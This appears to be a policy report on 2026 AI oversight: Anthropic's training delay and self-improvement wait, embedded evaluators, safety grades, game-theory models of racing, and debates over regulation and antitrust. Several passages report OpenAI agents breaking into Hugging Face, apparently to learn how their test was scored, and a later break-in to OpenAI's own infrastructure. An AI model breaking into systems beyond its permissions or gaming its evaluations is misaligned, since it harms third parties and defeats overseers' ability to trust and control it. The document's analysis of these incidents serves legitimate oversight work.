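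StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed "the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The delay will probably push back the next model's release, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing or selling models it has already trained.

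Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from other work to safety and security. Gangwar reports that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

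Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is poor evidence of what the delay will cost, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend. But it does suggest that a short, well-explained delay need not frighten shareholders.

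Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. This was a change from August, when the company said its guardrails already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so no policy required its partial pause in November.

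### The 14-day wait

Anthropic announced a second measure in November, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which is more than four times as long as his own company's wait.

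The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the rule would add at most 84 days of delay in total, and probably fewer, because the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude already leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

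A two-week wait could still be useful if evaluators used it to test the new model before the model gained influence over its successors. Whether a bad result would extend the wait matters more than how long the wait is.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. If that is right, none of the delays in 2026 was nearly long enough to achieve this. They would still be useful as practice, since a company that has never stopped a training run can't know how well its procedure for stopping one works.

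### Embedded evaluators in practice

By early December, OpenAI's new assessors had been at work for less than three weeks and had less access than Altman had promised. Anthropic has also begun hosting outside assessors, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The fullest public account of outsiders working inside a frontier company is still Wijk and colleagues' report on their Hugging Face investigation, which was a visit rather than a permanent posting.

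Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned, in their first report, how it had put the data together. After they pointed out gaps in a second report, OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set of records. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning.

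The visits changed what the public knows about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that they did it to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because hiding the answers would not have removed this apparent reason for the break-in.

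The terms also limited what the investigators could find. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the published version states that any removal important to the conclusions is disclosed. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

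METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, who can demand evidence by law and so don't need to be invited back.

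In a second example, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to study the company's speed rather than an accident. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. It is a good sign for the arrangement that Anthropic let them publish this in the weeks around its stock market debut, when critics were already accusing it of speeding up the AI race.

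None of these outsiders could stop a training run. An evaluator with lasting access, unlike anyone who visited in August, could have seen the two employees' emails before the attack, but would still have needed permission to tell anyone outside OpenAI about the emails. Whether the new agreements grant that permission matters more than how many days evaluators spend on site.

### The AI Safety Index

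The Future of Life Institute publishes letter grades for AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts judged eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which some companies did not return.

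| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

The grades rose over the year, especially OpenAI's. But no company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as people. So the companies improved least on the problem that several of them describe as the most serious, and most on things they could write down and publish.

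The trend is only approximate, because the indicators and the companies changed between editions. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, though it leaves the grading to the panel. The bigger limitation is that the index is a poor guide to what companies will do under pressure, although it is a reasonable guide to which ones have policies and explain them. OpenAI received the joint highest grade seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel had no way of knowing how well OpenAI isolated its test environments, or how its executives would respond to an inconvenient email.

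### Why did the companies hold back?

The law probably had little influence on the pauses. No law in force in 2026 required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training. California can fine a large developer for ignoring its published framework, but the fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. The EU's questions and California's suit came after OpenAI's August pause, but they may have affected the later decisions, when executives knew that regulators would ask what the company had done since July.

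Written policy had the most influence in August. A published threshold meant that once the test results came in, OpenAI had to slow down or explain publicly why it hadn't. Reporters could also compare the company's actions with the threshold. The later decisions were not based on a published threshold. Jain's "bar" and Anthropic's "higher standard" were judgements the companies made at the time.

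Publicity best explains the September decisions, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI paused training within hours of an embarrassing disclosure and held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. However, OpenAI described its two-week halt only after it had ended, and Anthropic had put off pretraining before Amodei told anyone outside the company.

Commercial interest is harder to separate from a company's other motives. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the first day of trading. Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and says rivals become interested in a practice once candidates cite it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. On his view, acting safely is often also in a company's interest. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*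 (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account: Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

Competition has been a weaker obstacle than the companies' policies assume, at least for short pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August while Anthropic said it had no need to, and three months later Anthropic delayed its own. No company has yet delayed long enough to lose a lead. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start pretraining or extend the delay. Its announced test is whether it is "satisfied" with its progress on safety and security, so outsiders will learn little from a January start unless the evaluators now working inside the company can say whether they are satisfied too.

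## Why has oversight advanced at some times and retreated at others?

Governments and companies added oversight quickly from mid-2023 to late 2024. In early 2025 the US government dropped its reporting requirements for AI companies, and several companies loosened their safety commitments, although the EU and some US states kept working on binding rules. Pressure for stricter rules grew again from spring 2026. People usually explain these changes by competition between companies, rivalry between the United States and China, industry money, public opinion, or shocks. Shocks fit the dates of the advances best, but the US retreat of 2025 had more to do with the change of president.

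### Competition between companies

If competition causes the retreats, we would expect companies to weaken the promises that could put them at a disadvantage to rivals. Much of the record fits this prediction. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

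Game theorists call this a commitment problem. Each company would accept a limit if it could count on the others to keep to it, but none can. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of this problem. Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

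| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both get 3, when each would have gotten 6 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help if there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

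A penalty changes this if it is large enough and likely enough. Suppose a regulator fines racers 10 points but catches only one in ten. The expected fine is 1 point, so racing is still the better choice. If inspections raise the chance of being caught to 40 per cent, the expected fine is 4 points. Racing is then worth 4 against a rival that holds back and −1 against one that races, so holding back is better in both cases. California's fines are too small to make holding back the better choice for a large developer.

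Verification can work even without a fine if the rival can respond. Suppose the payoffs are monthly. Two companies that both hold back all year get 72 each. A company that cheats gets 8 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, then 3 a month after that. If the rival notices after three months, the cheating company ends the year with 51. Cheating leaves it better off only if the rival fails to notice for more than about seven months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accordingly calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to slow down.

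The model is too simple in several ways. There are more than two developers, and some of the strongest are in China. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a three-month lead might be decisive, and noticing the cheating after three months would be too late. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 without a promise from anyone else, which the table implies no company would do. Competition alone also cannot explain the timing, since the companies were already racing when they made their first promises to the White House in July 2023.

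### Rivalry with China

If this explanation is right, American rules should loosen when China seems to be catching up. The timing of events in early 2025 fits this pattern, but DeepSeek cannot have caused the repeal of Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024. Two weeks after the release, Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge.

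Competition between countries does not explain other events well. California passed SB 53 eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Biden had imposed reporting requirements on American developers while restricting chip exports to China. China still reviews chatbots before release despite its fear of falling behind the United States.

Amodei uses the US-China rivalry to argue for both speed and caution. He rejects a halt to AI development because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wants tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down safely. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that his June 2026 essay combined a call for binding audits with a picture of AI as a strategic weapon. The rivalry has probably made a treaty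 harder to reach, but it does not reliably predict whether a country will regulate its own companies.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have rapidly increased their spending on politics. According to OpenSecrets, which compiles federal disclosures, 458 organisations lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 did in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000.

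Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state rules for AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums predate most of the midterm campaign, so they understate the total.

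Much of the industry wanted federal preemption of state laws most, but Congress had still not enacted it by December 2026, which suggests that this money did not decide the outcome. Lobbyists have done better at changing the contents of bills. New York softened the RAISE Act after negotiations. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed.

Companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, while Leading the Future's donors wanted fewer state laws. Spending may also win companies less goodwill than it once did. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 lawmakers and White House officials saw the current AI leaders as a growing political liability.

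### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who said they were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

The jump in 2023 coincides with the first big advance in oversight. But public concern barely moved between 2024 and 2025, when federal policy reversed. Americans were not asking for looser rules either. When Gallup asked them in spring 2025 which of two priorities the government should have, 80 per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

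Gallup's question may overstate support, since a question that mentioned losing to China would probably get a different answer. More importantly, the poll measures preferences, while politicians care more about what decides votes, and few Americans chose a candidate in 2024 because of AI policy.

That may have changed in the 2026 midterms, when voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", according to an observer quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Public opinion may also help explain why attempts to preempt state AI laws keep failing, since politicians who vote to block state protections have to defend that vote to their constituents. So far, public opinion seems to have done more to limit retreats in oversight than to bring about advances.

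### Shocks, and who was in office

A shock should produce a burst of activity that fades, which is roughly what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, China had regulated generative AI, leading American companies had made their White House commitments, Biden had signed his executive order on AI, and governments had met at Bletchley Park.

Two shocks followed in 2026. The first was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. In June Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had "become undeniable", and that Mythos was perhaps the best example. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to offer voluntary reviews of new models. The second shock came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, six companies had signed the White House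 Accord, and California had sued OpenAI.

Shocks mostly sped up pledges, declarations and investigations, while the laws, including some of the strictest rules, came out of years of ordinary legislative work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. No large AI accident preceded SB 53, and the governor of Illinois signed the audit law two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission's powers over model developers would have started in August 2026 regardless of what happened in July.

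A shock can move policy toward oversight or away from it. The shock of DeepSeek's R1 model led many American politicians to conclude that the United States should race harder.

The election explains the US retreat in January 2025 better than any of these factors. Rules were much easier to remove when one person could revoke them. The reporting duties Biden imposed on AI companies rested on an executive order, so his successor could end them in a day. Opponents of the EU's AI Act needed majorities in the European Parliament and among national governments to amend it, and they got a delay and some loosening.

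### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another laboratory.

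The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a precaution in case a slowdown becomes necessary. OpenAI backed the idea as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) argues that this groundwork has to come early, because companies and governments that wait for an emergency will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

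Amodei went further on 12 September and called for an immediate slowdown. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because nobody could have made good use of the time. Studying the dangers of the models of that time, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

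He proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. A few months earlier, a sceptic quoted by Scientific American had said that Musk "would never slow down". Musk gave up nothing by expressing support in September, so his support doesn't prove the sceptic wrong.

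In Washington the call ran into what the Associated Press, in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described as "political intransigence". On 30 November Amodei therefore set out what a law should contain. He wants it to cover at least five things, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious safety incidents.
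2. **Testing and auditing.** Government bodies or approved outsiders test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government can block the training, use or release of a model whose risks are unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's check whether the safeguards are really in place.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much stronger model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a regulator can extend the wait.
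5. **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds until its safeguards meet the standard for that level.

Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

OpenAI answered the same day with two principles: changeable limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. By Pachocki's figures, the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later models are below 0.8.

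A shared number would make a limit easier to check, but perplexity misses a lot. Companies would have to measure it on the same test data, and it mainly reflects a model's first stage of training. Two models with the same score could differ enormously in how well they act as agents, the ability that caused the trouble in July. OpenAI also did not suggest where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes reads OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but it is hard to refute until somebody sets a number.

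### Is it regulatory capture?

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves at the expense of competitors or the public. He was objecting to model legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training operations. He estimated that today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. The thresholds in California and New York are 10^26.

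The proposed definition also counts later training. Suppose a start-up takes a freely available model built with 10^25 operations and adapts it with another 10^22. The adaptation adds a thousandth of the original computation, but on Sacks's reading the start-up would need risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A big laboratory can spread those fixed costs over one family of models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks they would be ruinous for the many small custom models that businesses use.

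Sacks is right that the threshold would cover far more than the frontier, whatever Amodei intended. But lawmakers could easily fix this by raising the number or by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties, as the states do. They could also copy the EU's guidelines, which generally treat a company that adapts a model as its new provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Anthropic resisted those changes, the charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

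His argument is weaker against the plan as a whole, because the government's power to block training would most affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen also mention that safety advocates have long worried that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards, so exempting every small model would also carry risks.

Critics on the left share some of Sacks's suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the company winning it set the pace. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate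 AI*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design. This seems the most sensible response to a company's interest in a rule, which is a poor reason to have no rule at all.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

The payoff table above also describes price-fixing. Two sellers would both do better with high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law bars them from agreeing to keep prices high, because customers benefit when they compete. A court could see a joint delay of better AI models as a similar scheme.

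On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made the popular objection that the companies wanted to suspend the law so they could "form a cartel".

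The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. Several public statements supporting a slowdown are weak evidence of a secret agreement.

A real agreement among AI companies to delay models would be much riskier under antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Good intentions might not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures.

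Even so, most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for its *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan, and that process would suit an agreement to share test results or report incidents. An exemption broad enough to cover release dates could also protect deals that have little to do with safety. Legislation like Amodei's would mostly avoid the problem, since companies can obey a law without agreeing on anything with their rivals.

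### The case against more binding rules

The best case against further rules on developers rests on the view that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, not on anyone's motives. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If the same is true in most fields, governments have more time than the companies claim.

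They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules for a handful of AI companies would delay a dangerous ability only by months, until someone else offered it. Better defences would work no matter who built the model. A bank that fixes its software is safer from hacking with any AI model, and a DNA supplier that screens orders for dangerous sequences can stop a would-be attacker who uses any chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

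Rules on developers also have drawbacks. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors concentrate power and create single points of failure. Thresholds go out of date, as the EU's already has. Regulators who cannot keep up may end up merely collecting paperwork, and officials have limited time and political support.

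Kapoor and colleagues count making models safe as one of several defences, but object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe. They also want institutions reformed and accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. They do not themselves conclude that governments should leave developers alone.

The case is weakest on what happens inside laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any hospital or bank had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Resilience also depends on information that developers hold. Companies with early access to Mythos could look for flaws in their software before attackers had the model, but only because Anthropic delayed its general release. Incident reports and outside tests would give other defenders the same kind of warning.

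*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong. The better test is whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had written on their own, and they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, says that an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis threw mathematics into disarray, but proving a theorem is a task with a checkable answer.

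But AI can speed up research without being able to write a good paper unaided, and METR's researchers believed it was already doing that at Anthropic. If the speedup continues, it becomes easier to justify a compulsory wait before new models help build their successors. If progress stalls on open-ended work, the wait would be a large burden with little benefit. Audits and incident reports are less burdensome and would be useful in either case, partly because they would help show which is happening.
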